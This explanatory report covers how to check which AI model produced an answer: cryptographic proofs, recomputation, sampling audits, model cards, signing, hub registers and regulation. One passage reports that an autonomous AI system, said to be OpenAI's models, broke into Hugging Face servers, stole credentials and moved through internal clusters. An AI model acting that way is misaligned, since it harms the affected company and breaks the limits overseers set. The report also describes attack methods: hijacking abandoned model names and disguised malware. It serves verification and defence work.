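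Soundness comes from random checks. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies the inputs 4 and 6 by the weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The results are 2 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 14 and 3 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 42. After the host states them, the checker picks two random numbers, say 7 and 2, and combines the results: 7 × 14 + 2 × 42 = 182. Combining the two rows of weights the same way gives 20 and 17, and 20 × 4 + 17 × 6 is also 182. If the host had claimed 14 and 43, the first sum would have been 184, which doesn't match.

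The checker can use the same combined row to test this layer's results for every token in a long reply, which takes far less work than repeating all the multiplications. The checker doesn't have the weights, so the host supplies the combined row and proves that it matches the commitment. A real system also masks such values with random numbers, because enough combined rows would reveal the weights.

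The host must not know the random numbers in advance. If it did, it could claim 16 and 35, which also give 182. Real systems use whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$, so a wrong result passes the check for only one in $p$ choices of the random numbers. To avoid a long exchange of messages, the software derives the random numbers by hashing everything the host has already stated. For steps in a model that aren't multiplications, the host can show that each input-output pair appears in a published table.

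### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company's Frontier Red Team built with researchers at EPFL, MIT, StarkWare and elsewhere. It produces a zkSNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof that the checker can verify without exchanging messages with the host.

Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

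| Step | Who does it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | Host, once per model | About 39 minutes, good for roughly 16 million requests |
| Prove the answers | Host | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip |
| Download the evidence | Customer | 6.5 MB once, then 18.78 MB per 1,024-token request |
| Check a proof | Customer | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

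The limit of 16 million requests is generous, since one chip proving 110 tokens per second would need almost five years to reach it with full-length requests. The checker doesn't need a GPU or the weights. The download size is more of a nuisance, since 1,024 tokens of English text take up only about 4 KB.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it proves many requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the speed to three design choices. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights per token, and the work of proving grows with that number, not with all 400 billion. FlashProve also waits until a reply is finished and then processes all its tokens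 together, whereas the model had to write them one at a time. Finally, it feeds the weights to the GPU a piece at a time from about 290 GB of ordinary memory, so one 80 GB GPU is enough.

Customers would get the proof well after the reply. A batch of 24 requests takes nearly four minutes to prove. The host can prove a single request in about a minute, but the speed drops to 17 tokens per second, so each request takes about six times as much chip time to prove. An auditor can wait four minutes, but waiting for a proof at every step would be impractical for a programming agent that makes dozens of requests in a row. The agent could instead keep working and collect the proofs afterwards.

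The main obstacle is the cost to the host. Pogorelec reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. If a million tokens cost a host \$0.50 to produce, proving them would add \$36 to \$47. Running the model in a TEE costs a few percent extra, so a customer who trusts the chip makers has little reason to pay for a proof of every answer.

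### What FlashProve has yet to show

The prototype accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is enough for a short question and its answer but not for a long document or a typical programming task. Anthropic used a 4-bit copy of Llama 4 Maverick, so its proofs tie answers to that copy and not to the 16-bit weights. A host that advertises the 16-bit version would have to commit to those weights, and the speed might differ. The cost comparison also involves two different versions of the model, because Razzaq notes that the ordinary run used an 8-bit version.

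Soundness also depends on the software that checks the proofs. Constantin reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped build the system. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. FlashProve therefore comes with two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean. The Lean proofs show that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

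Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. That is reassuring about accidental errors, but a cheating host would look for an unusual proof on which they disagree. The Sigstore flaw that Chainguard found was also a mismatch between a sound scheme and its code. For an important answer, a customer could run both verifiers and rely on the slow one.

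Someone also has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express the guarantee a customer wants. Anthropic provides an interactive visualizer to help with this. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, advises readers to test AI-generated Lean code before relying on a claim that a proof was checked in Lean. It says that in many cases nobody has done this systematically, including for OpenAI's recent release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. The advice applies to any Lean code in FlashProve that Claude wrote.

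No part of the program that produces the proofs has been formally verified. This matters more to the host than to customers. A correct verifier will reject any invalid proof that a faulty prover produces, but a fault in the prover could still leak information about the secret weights.

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that no lab has announced plans to use FlashProve. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

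### DeepProve and a commercial rival

DeepProve, from the company Lagrange Labs and several universities, appeared about five months earlier. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, describe it as the first efficient system to prove every token of a reply. Earlier work had proved only a single token or one component of the calculation. DeepProve relies on the sum-check protocol, which uses random numbers to reduce a claim about a huge sum to one that is easy to check, much as in the example with 7 and 2. It handles the other steps with lookup tables. Like FlashProve, it saves work by certifying the finished reply instead of replaying how the model wrote it.

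| | DeepProve | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Proving speed | 2.9 tokens per second for GPT-2, 1.4 for Gemma 3 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Time to check a proof | 1 to 3.7 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds |

Spreading the work over several machines raised DeepProve's best speed to about 31 tokens per second. FlashProve is much faster, and on a far larger model than GPT-2, whose biggest version has only 1.5 billion weights. The two teams didn't test the same models under the same conditions, though, so the ratio of the speeds doesn't fairly measure how much better one method is. DeepProve's advantage is that customers can check its proofs more quickly.

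A start-up called Attestable announced a system in August 2026, along with \$20 million in funding. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable claims to have made practical zero-knowledge proofs possible. The system accepts up to 16,000 tokens, far more than FlashProve does, but Attestable labels its benchmarks "alpha results". The system also rounds the model's matrix multiplications to whole numbers. Customers should ask whether the host also uses the rounded model to answer, because otherwise the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the reply.

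### Recomputing an answer

A verifier that holds the weights can check a reply without a zero-knowledge proof by running the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model and seeing whether the results match. This usually takes less computation than generating the reply, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together. But it still needs enough memory to hold the model. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 TB even at 4 bits per weight, which requires at least 18 chips with 80 GB each. Few customers have that much hardware, but one verifier could serve thousands of them.

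Because of rounding noise, the verifier can't just compare hashes of the results. In 2025, researchers at Prime Intellect published TOPLOC, a method that tolerates small differences. For every 32 tokens, the host takes the 128 largest activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) from the final layer and stores them as a polynomial, a formula that reproduces each value from its position in the list.

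Suppose the host keeps only two activations, 5 at position 3 and 15 at position 8. The formula $2k - 1$, where $k$ is the position, gives both values, so the host sends just the coefficients 2 and −1. The verifier runs the same model and finds its largest activations at the same positions, 5.0 and 15.1. The formula gives 5 and 15, which is close enough to pass. Another model might have its largest activations at positions 2 and 6, with values 9 and 4. The formula gives 3 and 11 there, so the check fails.

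TOPLOC's record is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for a 1,024-token reply. FlashProve's proof for a request of that length is more than 2,000 times larger. In the researchers' experiments, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision they tried, and raised no false alarms when the verifier used a different type of GPU.

TOPLOC acknowledges that a host can have a cheaper model write the reply, then run the finished text through the named model once to produce the right activations. The record shows that the named model processed the reply, but not that it chose the words. Karvonen and colleagues' DiFR can also check the choice of words. The host and the verifier agree on the seed of the random number generator, so the verifier can work out which token the software should have picked at each position. In their tests, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish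 a 4-bit copy from the original almost without error.

### The cost of repeatable computation

Any tolerance for noise could let some cheating go undetected. A host could remove the need for that tolerance by making its computation exactly repeatable, so that an honest recomputation matches in every bit. Its software would have to add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it was processing at once. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, achieved this in 2025 but lost about 20% of the model's throughput. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the software it wrote for its V4 model, which suggests that most of that loss was avoidable. The verifier would probably still need the same type of chip and software version as the host.

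*LLM-42*, the paper that traced the noise to batching, proposes making only selected requests repeatable, so that the others run at full speed. This works when a customer asks for repeatability beforehand, but not for random checks, because the host can't know which requests a verifier will choose and has to make all of them repeatable.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between recomputation and a full proof. The host records the intermediate results of its calculation and commits to them with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks random paths through the network, from the output back to the input, and the host reveals only the entries along those paths. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Soundness is weaker because a wrong value may lie off the chosen paths, but the method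 detected every attack that Anchuri and colleagues tried on Llama-2-7B.

Another proposed scheme uses two competing hosts. If they disagree about an answer, a referee compares their records of the computation at the halfway point, then at the middle of the half where they first diverge, and keeps halving until it finds the first step in dispute. With a million steps this takes about 20 rounds, and the referee has to compute only the disputed step. The scheme identifies the right answer if at least one host is honest.

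### Checking one answer in a hundred

A verifier doesn't have to check every answer to catch a host that cheats often. The host must fix its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will choose, or it could use the genuine model for those alone. The procedure could go like this:

1. At the end of each day, the host builds a Merkle tree over all its prompts and answers and publishes the root.
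2. Customers check that the answers they received are in the tree. Otherwise the host could fill the tree with genuine answers and send customers different ones.
3. The verifier picks 1% of the entries at random.
4. The host proves those answers, or the verifier recomputes them. If the host fails to produce a proof, the answer counts as substituted, whatever excuse the host gives.

If the verifier chooses each answer with probability $s$ and the host has substituted $m$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

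$$1 - (1-s)^m.$$

With $s = 0.01$ and $m = 299$, this comes to 95%. Each proof costs 72 times as much as the answer it covers, so proving 1% of answers adds about 72% to the host's computing bill. A lower rate of checking costs less but lets more substitutions through before the verifier is likely to notice:

| Share of answers proved | Substitutions that give a 95% chance of detection | Added to the bill |
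|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 720% |
| 1% | 299 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.2% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.72% |

Even the lowest rate is enough for a busy host. Suppose it answers a million requests a day and uses a cheaper model for 20% of them. Proving one answer in 10,000 would expose at least one of the 200,000 substitutions almost every day. Mixing in genuine answers hid the substitutes from the statistical tests, but it doesn't hide them here because each proof covers a single answer. Recomputation is even cheaper. If recomputing an answer costs no more than producing it did, checking 1% of answers adds at most 1% to the bill.

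Random checks protect customers as a group better than they protect any one of them. If 1% of replies are checked, an attacker who alters a single important reply, such as the result of a security review, has a 99% chance of avoiding the check. A customer who depends on one particular answer should ask for a proof of that answer, which would cost little in absolute terms.

An outside verifier also sees the prompts it checks. Customers with confidential prompts could instead pick replies at random from those they have already received and ask the host to prove that each came from the claimed model. The host would need to sign each reply when sending it, so that a customer couldn't later invent one and accuse the host of substituting another model.

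### Which model the commitment belongs to

A host could commit to a small model, label it Kimi K3, and correctly prove that every answer came from the committed weights. The proofs would pass because they tie answers to the commitment, not the model's name. They would still establish that the host never changed the weights, which is useful. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, singles out this use as feasible and commercially valuable because it would let an auditor or user check whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated.

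To connect a commitment with a model's name, somebody has to compare the commitment with that model's weights. As with attested hashes, outsiders can do this only for an open-weight model, by recomputing the commitment from the developer's signed files, provided the host reveals any random number it used. For a closed model such as Fable 5, Anthropic would have to publish a signed statement of which commitment belongs to that name, preferably in a public register, and issue a new one whenever it changed the weights. Customers could then hold Anthropic to that statement, but most would still have to trust Anthropic that it is true.

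## Reading a model card as evidence of identity

Most developers already publish a model card, which states what their model is. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues introduced the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) because they were worried about models that worked badly for some people without warning. The graduate student Joy Buolamwini, for example, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. A card would be one or two pages long and show how well a model performed for different groups, and for combinations such as age and sex together.

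The proposed card has nine sections. The first lists the developer and the model's date and version, so that users can tell whether they have the latest release and match known bugs to the right version. The suggested fields don't include a hash. Mitchell and colleagues were trying to prevent people from using a genuine model for the wrong job, and a hash wouldn't have helped with that.

The system cards that large AI labs now publish are much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including cybersecurity, the model's honesty and its possible welfare.

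### An open-weight card, line by line

Moonshot and NVIDIA have each written a model card for Kimi K2.6, so we can compare a developer's card with a distributor's. Moonshot has since released the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot's card for K2.6, which Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* reproduces on a hub for Dell's customers, is a few screens long.

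| Moonshot's statement | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| The model has 61 layers and 384 experts, and uses 8 of the experts for each token | Anyone who downloads the configuration file |
| It has a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits | Anyone who downloads the weights |
| It scores 96.4% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition | Anyone with the hardware to run it |
| It scores 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark | An auditor, preferably with Moonshot's in-house testing framework |
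| Its quantisation method is the one Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking | An auditor with access to Moonshot's training records |

Moonshot describes its tests in useful detail, including the temperature, the maximum length of answers and the number of runs. It ran most of the tests with top-p at 1.0 but recommends 0.95 for everyday use, so a user who follows the recommendation isn't using quite the same settings that produced most of the scores.

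The card has no release date, hash or revision number, and no information about the training data. According to the card, K2.6 has the same architecture as its predecessor, K2.5. A host that served K2.5 under the newer name would therefore match the card on the details that are easiest to check, such as layers, experts and vocabulary.

The remaining evidence is the benchmark scores. A user who wants to know whether a host is running K2.6 or K2.5 should pick the benchmark on which they differ most. On AIME 2026, K2.6 scored 96.4% and K2.5 scored 95.8%. With one attempt at each of the 30 problems, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, several times the gap between the models. APEX-Agents, a test of office work, distinguishes them much better. On the 452 tasks Moonshot used, K2.6 scored 27.9% and K2.5 scored 11.5%, with a standard error of only about 2.1 points. A high score there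 would rule out K2.5, but it would not establish that the model is K2.6.

### A system card, line by line

A customer can check far less of a closed model's card:

| Anthropic's statement | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| The model's knowledge extends to June 2026 | Users, roughly, by asking about events before and after that date |
| Anthropic's web crawler obeys websites' instructions about crawling | Website owners, for their own sites |
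| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights | An auditor with access to both copies |
| Unless stated otherwise, the test results come from the final snapshots of the model | An auditor with Anthropic's test records |
| The model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | An auditor with the monitoring logs |
| The training data is a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic text | Nobody, because the description is too vague to test |

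Until an auditor gets that access, readers have only Anthropic's word for most of these statements. The company ran most of the evaluations itself. It also had outside evaluators test different iterations of the model, so it is unclear how closely each tested iteration matched the released version.

Anthropic says which configuration each test used, as it did for Fable 5, but it describes Mythos 5.1 less consistently. The summary calls it the same model with "more permissive safeguards" in certain fields, but the section on evaluations says it has no safeguards. A vetted customer therefore can't tell whether the Mythos 5.1 results apply to the service they will get.

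### Text beside a model

The main weakness of both cards is that they are separate from the weights. Anyone can copy a card unchanged and put it beside another model. Without a hash or a dated version, even an honest developer's card can easily end up describing the wrong release.

Model names don't help much with identification when versions follow each other so quickly. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card on 1 September 2026 and replaced the model ten weeks later, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The new version has its own system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A reader who searches for "the Fable system card" now has at least three to choose from.

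Developers sometimes mix up their own models. One day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic labeled figures in three sections Mythos instead of Fable, and corrected them two days after publication. These errors were small and Anthropic recorded the corrections openly, but they show that the name next to a result is weak evidence of which model produced it.

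Cards also change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September 2026 and had six entries in its change log by the end of the month. One corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because OpenAI had misconfigured the original tests. Anyone who used the card to choose Astra for medical work in the first 19 days relied on the wrong scores. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and can differ from the scores it published at launch, so the same model name can refer to different versions even in the developer's own tables.

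### Binding the card to the weights

The simplest fix is to treat the card as one of the model's files. If the card is in the same folder as the weights and the developer lists it in the signed manifest, one signature covers both, and the signature check fails if someone moves the card to another model. But the developer has to sign the release again after every change to the card, even a corrected typo.

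CoSAI describes a more flexible arrangement. The OMS signature format already stores the manifest as a structured statement that pairs each file with its hash, and a developer could add the model card to that statement as another field. Other parties could sign separate statements about the same hash. For example, an evaluator could sign a test score together with the hash, so readers would know exactly which files the score applied to.

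A related document, the bill of materials, is a machine-readable list of the parts that went into a piece of software. For a model, it can list the weights, the training data and the programs used. The best-established format, SPDX, is an international standard with a field for each file's hash. But C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* points out that SPDX files in version 2.3 are unsigned, so an attacker who swaps a model can change the hash in the list to match.

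C2PA is an industry standard for signed records of where photographs and videos came from, known as Content Credentials. Its guidance extends them to models:

1. The developer lists each of the model's files with its address and hash.
2. It adds the ingredients, meaning whatever it made the model from. A fine-tuned model has two, the base model and the fine-tuning data, and each can have its own credential.
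3. It signs the whole record, which it can store in a separate file beside the model.

A chain of such records could replace much of the guesswork in lineage testing if every developer in the chain told the truth. C2PA also proposes attaching a credential to a model's output that links to the model's own credential. This adds little for a hosted model unless something else constrains the host, because a host that lies about its model can also sign a false credential.

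All of this is at an early stage. C2PA lists linking model cards under future guidance. Its worked example, a model that finds brain tumours in scans, gives the same hash for the design file, the weights and the training data. The hash is evidently a placeholder, and a developer who copied it could not use it to check any of them. NVIDIA's signatures in its NGC catalogue show that signing a model's files works at scale, but when CoSAI published its guidance in September 2025, the OMS software did not yet support signed claims about a model's origin.

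### What a distributor vouches for

NVIDIA offers Kimi K2.6 through its own API. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* (2026) names Moonshot as the developer, links to Moonshot's card and states that the model is "not owned or developed by NVIDIA". This labelling is honest, but even a customer who trusts NVIDIA can't tell from the page which files the company is running. The page gives the version only as "Kimi-K2.6 (2026)", with no hash or revision.

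NVIDIA almost certainly copied the 16 benchmark scores on the page from Moonshot, because all 16 match Moonshot's figures to the decimal place and repeated runs of the same model vary. The scores therefore don't independently confirm Moonshot's results, and they aren't evidence that NVIDIA's endpoint achieves them. A reader could easily assume that NVIDIA ran the benchmarks itself, because the page lists the scores next to the name of the hardware NVIDIA used for testing.

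NVIDIA also links to a paper as the "Kimi K2.6 Technical Report", but Hugging Face lists that paper as *Kimi K2.5: Visual Agentic Intelligence*. The paper documents a different version, though much of it probably still applies to K2.6 because the two models share an architecture.

The K2.6 card is in some respects less informative than the earlier K2.5 card. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5* (2026) lists the version as v1.0, the weight precision as 4 bits and the training data as about 15 trillion tokens. The K2.6 card omits the precision, and the word "Undisclosed" appears seven times in its entries on training and test data.

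NVIDIA also packages K2.6 for customers to run themselves, and its *Kimi-K2.6* page for that package carries the same disclaimer. If NVIDIA signs the package, the signature will show that these are the files NVIDIA meant to distribute, but not that they are Moonshot's files. NVIDIA could easily make that second claim by publishing the revision it downloaded and the hashes it found. For now, it vouches for its service and packaging and refers questions about the contents to Moonshot.

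### What the law requires

Documentation used to be voluntary. Anthropic now says its safety framework is designed to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act will follow in January.

| Law | In force | What developers must publish | Must they identify the exact version? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
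| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | A summary of the training data | The Act doesn't require a hash, but the code's form asks for one where available | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A report on each new or substantially modified frontier model; large developers add a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | They must give a release date but no hash | \$1 million per violation |
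| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No hash | \$1 million, then \$3 million for repeat violations |

The EU rules come closest to dealing with identity. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give part of it to companies that build on the model. Free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The voluntary code of practice includes a form for this documentation, where the developer names the versions covered and gives evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash if it distributes files or the service's address if it doesn't. Regulators can ask for the completed form, but the developer doesn't have to publish it, so a customer who needs the hash may never see it. The European Commission can fine a developer that responds to its requests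 with incorrect or misleading information.

California's ban on false statements is narrower. It covers materially false or misleading statements by developers about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, and by large developers about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, and only large developers can be fined. A company that put the wrong version number on a benchmark table would probably not break this law. Ordinary rules against deceptive selling might apply if the error misled customers, but the customers would have to show which model they had received, and the model card wouldn't help them do that.

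Many open-weight models fall outside California's law altogether. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active weight per token. For the 15 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained K2.5, starting from an earlier model, that gives

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{24}.$$

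The threshold is about 35 times higher. Moonshot hasn't disclosed the figure for K2.6, and the estimate leaves out the training of the earlier model, but K2.6 is probably well below the threshold.

### How complete the disclosures are

*What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, found that the cards had a moderate effect on downloads. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to write a card, but they gain little by filling in the awkward parts.

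The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published last December, scored large developers on 100 points of disclosure. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though part of the drop may reflect new questions and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so commercial pressure alone doesn't explain low disclosure. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened after release. The index was published before the EU's fines and California's law took effect, so it can't show whether either has changed what developers disclose.

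## Looking a model up in a hub or a public register

Most people find open-weight models through a hub, so the hub already works as a register, although nobody designed it as one. On Hugging Face, a model's full name consists of the account name, a slash, and the model name, as in distilbert/distilgpt2. Only the account name gives any clue to the publisher, because account owners can give their models any name.

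### What an account name and a badge establish

Account names are unique, but anyone can register any name that isn't taken. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Organization Verification*, the user abdusahmbzuai asked how the company verifies organisations, and an employee answered that staff do it by hand. Another user complained that strangers had registered their organisation's name and were using its logo. The employee, who took this to be about the company Jina AI, pointed out that the account had no "Verified" badge. The suggested remedies were to have Hugging Face ask the holder to hand over the name, to contact Hugging Face's legal department, or to open an account under a slightly different name, which could have left the real company with the less obvious name.

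The badge shows that Hugging Face has linked the account to an internet domain, typically through its members' email addresses. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* lists the badge as part of the Team and Enterprise plans, so many honest publishers won't have one. Hugging Face can also refuse a badge to a genuine organisation. In *Organization domain name denied even though I am from that organization*, a researcher reports that Hugging Face verified one of their company's two accounts and rejected the other without notifying them.

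Even a correctly awarded badge applies to the account, not the files, so files uploaded with a stolen access token appear under the badge too. Other services also rely on these accounts. Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark* offers to mark test results as verified if they come through an account associated with the organisation on Hugging Face, so a mistake about who owns an account could also make the verification of those results wrong.

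According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file for malware each time somebody changes a repository. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so the absence of a warning doesn't mean that the file is clean. The hub also displays the results of the security company JFrog's scans of model files, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains. In October 2025 VirusTotal (2025) announced that it would connect its own analysis to the hub. All these scanners look for harmful code, so they would not detect that somebody had uploaded a small model under a large model's name.

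### Abandoned names

In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that an account name on Hugging Face can pass to a new owner without its users noticing. When somebody deletes an account, its name becomes available again. A stranger can register it, upload a model under the old model's name, and wait for other people's software to download it.

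| | Owner deletes the account | Owner moves the model to a new account, then deletes the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | Downloads fail | Downloads still work, because the hub redirects them |
| After the takeover | Users get the stranger's model | The redirect stops and users get the stranger's model |

The case with the redirect is more dangerous, since users never see an error that might make them look into it.

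Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI, which lets customers deploy models straight from Hugging Face. Google still listed several models as verified although their authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing a program that connected back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the isolated environment it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim.

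Google has scanned for abandoned models every day since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and it no longer lets customers deploy the ones it finds. The researchers also told Hugging Face and Microsoft, but wrote that the risk remained. Hugging Face does not seem to have announced a ban on reusing names since then.

Users can protect themselves by specifying the exact revision of a model they want. Hugging Face stores models in Git, a system for tracking changes to files, which gives every saved state of a repository an identifier. Git computes this identifier from the hashes of all the files and the identifier of the previous state, so the identifier works much like the hash of a manifest. If a stranger has taken over a model's name, a program that requests the original revision will fail to download it, because the stranger's repository doesn't contain that revision.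 Saraf and Balassiano also advise companies to keep their own copies of important models and to search their code for model names, which appear in default settings and even in comments.

A fixed revision, like a recorded hash, doesn't help if the model was already the wrong one. Users also still rely on the hub to send the right files.

### Look-alikes and a break-in in 2026

Security companies have long warned about accounts whose names resemble those of well-known firms, for example in Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. Such a fake takes little work to make. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. Its makers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added an instruction to run a program. On Windows, the program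 downloaded malware that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The program fetched its commands in a function named "_verify_checksum_integrity", so anyone skimming the code might have mistaken the attack for a security check.

The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated both numbers. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. HiddenLayer also found that on 24 April another account had uploaded six repositories containing nearly the same malicious program, with names that mentioned DeepSeek, Qwen and other known models.

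Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it. Pinning the model to one revision would not have protected its users, because the program fetched its instructions from an outside website, where the attackers could change them. Checking the account name would have helped, because it was "Open-OSS", not OpenAI. The fake's popularity was misleading evidence and drew more people to it.

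The hub was breached in July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, and tightened its controls and alerts.

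Hugging Face said it had verified that its own software packages were clean. It also said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models. That is probably right, but users had to trust the company on this unless the model's developer had signed the files.

### Official registers in the EU and China

Two official registers could in principle give users a source that doesn't depend on a hub.

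| | EU database | China's filing system |
|---|---|---|
| What companies register | High-risk AI systems, and systems in the same fields that they consider not high-risk | Generative AI services for the public |
| Who checks the entry | The provider enters it; some systems also need a certificate from an independent body | Regulators review the filing before launch |
| What the public sees | Most fields, with exceptions for policing, migration and critical infrastructure | Name, company, region, date and filing number |
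| What identifies the weights | Nothing that the law requires | Nothing |

The EU database registers AI systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, not the models inside them. *Annex VIII* of the EU AI Act requires the provider to give its name and address, the system's purpose, and its status, such as on the market, withdrawn or recalled. The provider must also give the trade name and any "additional unambiguous reference" that makes the system traceable. A provider could put a hash there, but no field requires a hash or the name of the underlying model. If the provider switched the applicant-ranking tool from Kimi K3 to a smaller model, the entry could stay the same.

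Under the EU AI Act, the public part of the database is meant to be free and machine-readable. Under *Article 49*, entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control go in a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Systems for critical infrastructure are listed in national registers instead.

The EU changed these rules in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, more than a year later than planned. Registration is in the same chapter of the Act, so companies probably don't have to register before then either. The amendment also shortened the database entries for systems that providers consider not high-risk. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons there, but the Official Journal of the European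 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) still requires them to document their assessment and allows national authorities to ask for it.

A separate provision requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. This list would be closer to a register of models, but it doesn't have to include hashes.

Since August 2023, China has required filings for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The company first assesses its own service under a standard that calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and regulators then review the filing. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also put questions to the models themselves. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had listed 346 services.

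This check is much more thorough than the EU's, but it mainly covers what the model will say, particularly about politics. The public list has no version numbers, so a chatbot could get new weights without any visible change to its entry. Apps built on a listed model must display the model's name and filing number. That rule would be worth copying elsewhere, because it at least commits the app's operator to a definite claim about which model the app uses.

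### Proposals for a register of models

Researchers have proposed registers that would list the models themselves. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly called for national ones in 2023, arguing that governments need to know which large models exist before they can regulate them. In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues suggest that developers report a model's architecture, its size, and the data and computing power used to train it. The United States briefly had a similar requirement under an executive order of October 2023, which made developers report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but the reports were not public and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

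These proposals aim to inform governments about powerful models. A user who wants to identify a model needs much less information, but that information must be public.

A public register of models would need little storage. At 1 KB per entry, a register of all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face would take up 2.9 GB, which fits on a phone. Most of the work would be checking who the publishers are, and that depends on the number of publishers, not the number of models. One person checking one publisher each working day would need about three months to check the 61 in Liu and Tsai's study of popular quantised models.

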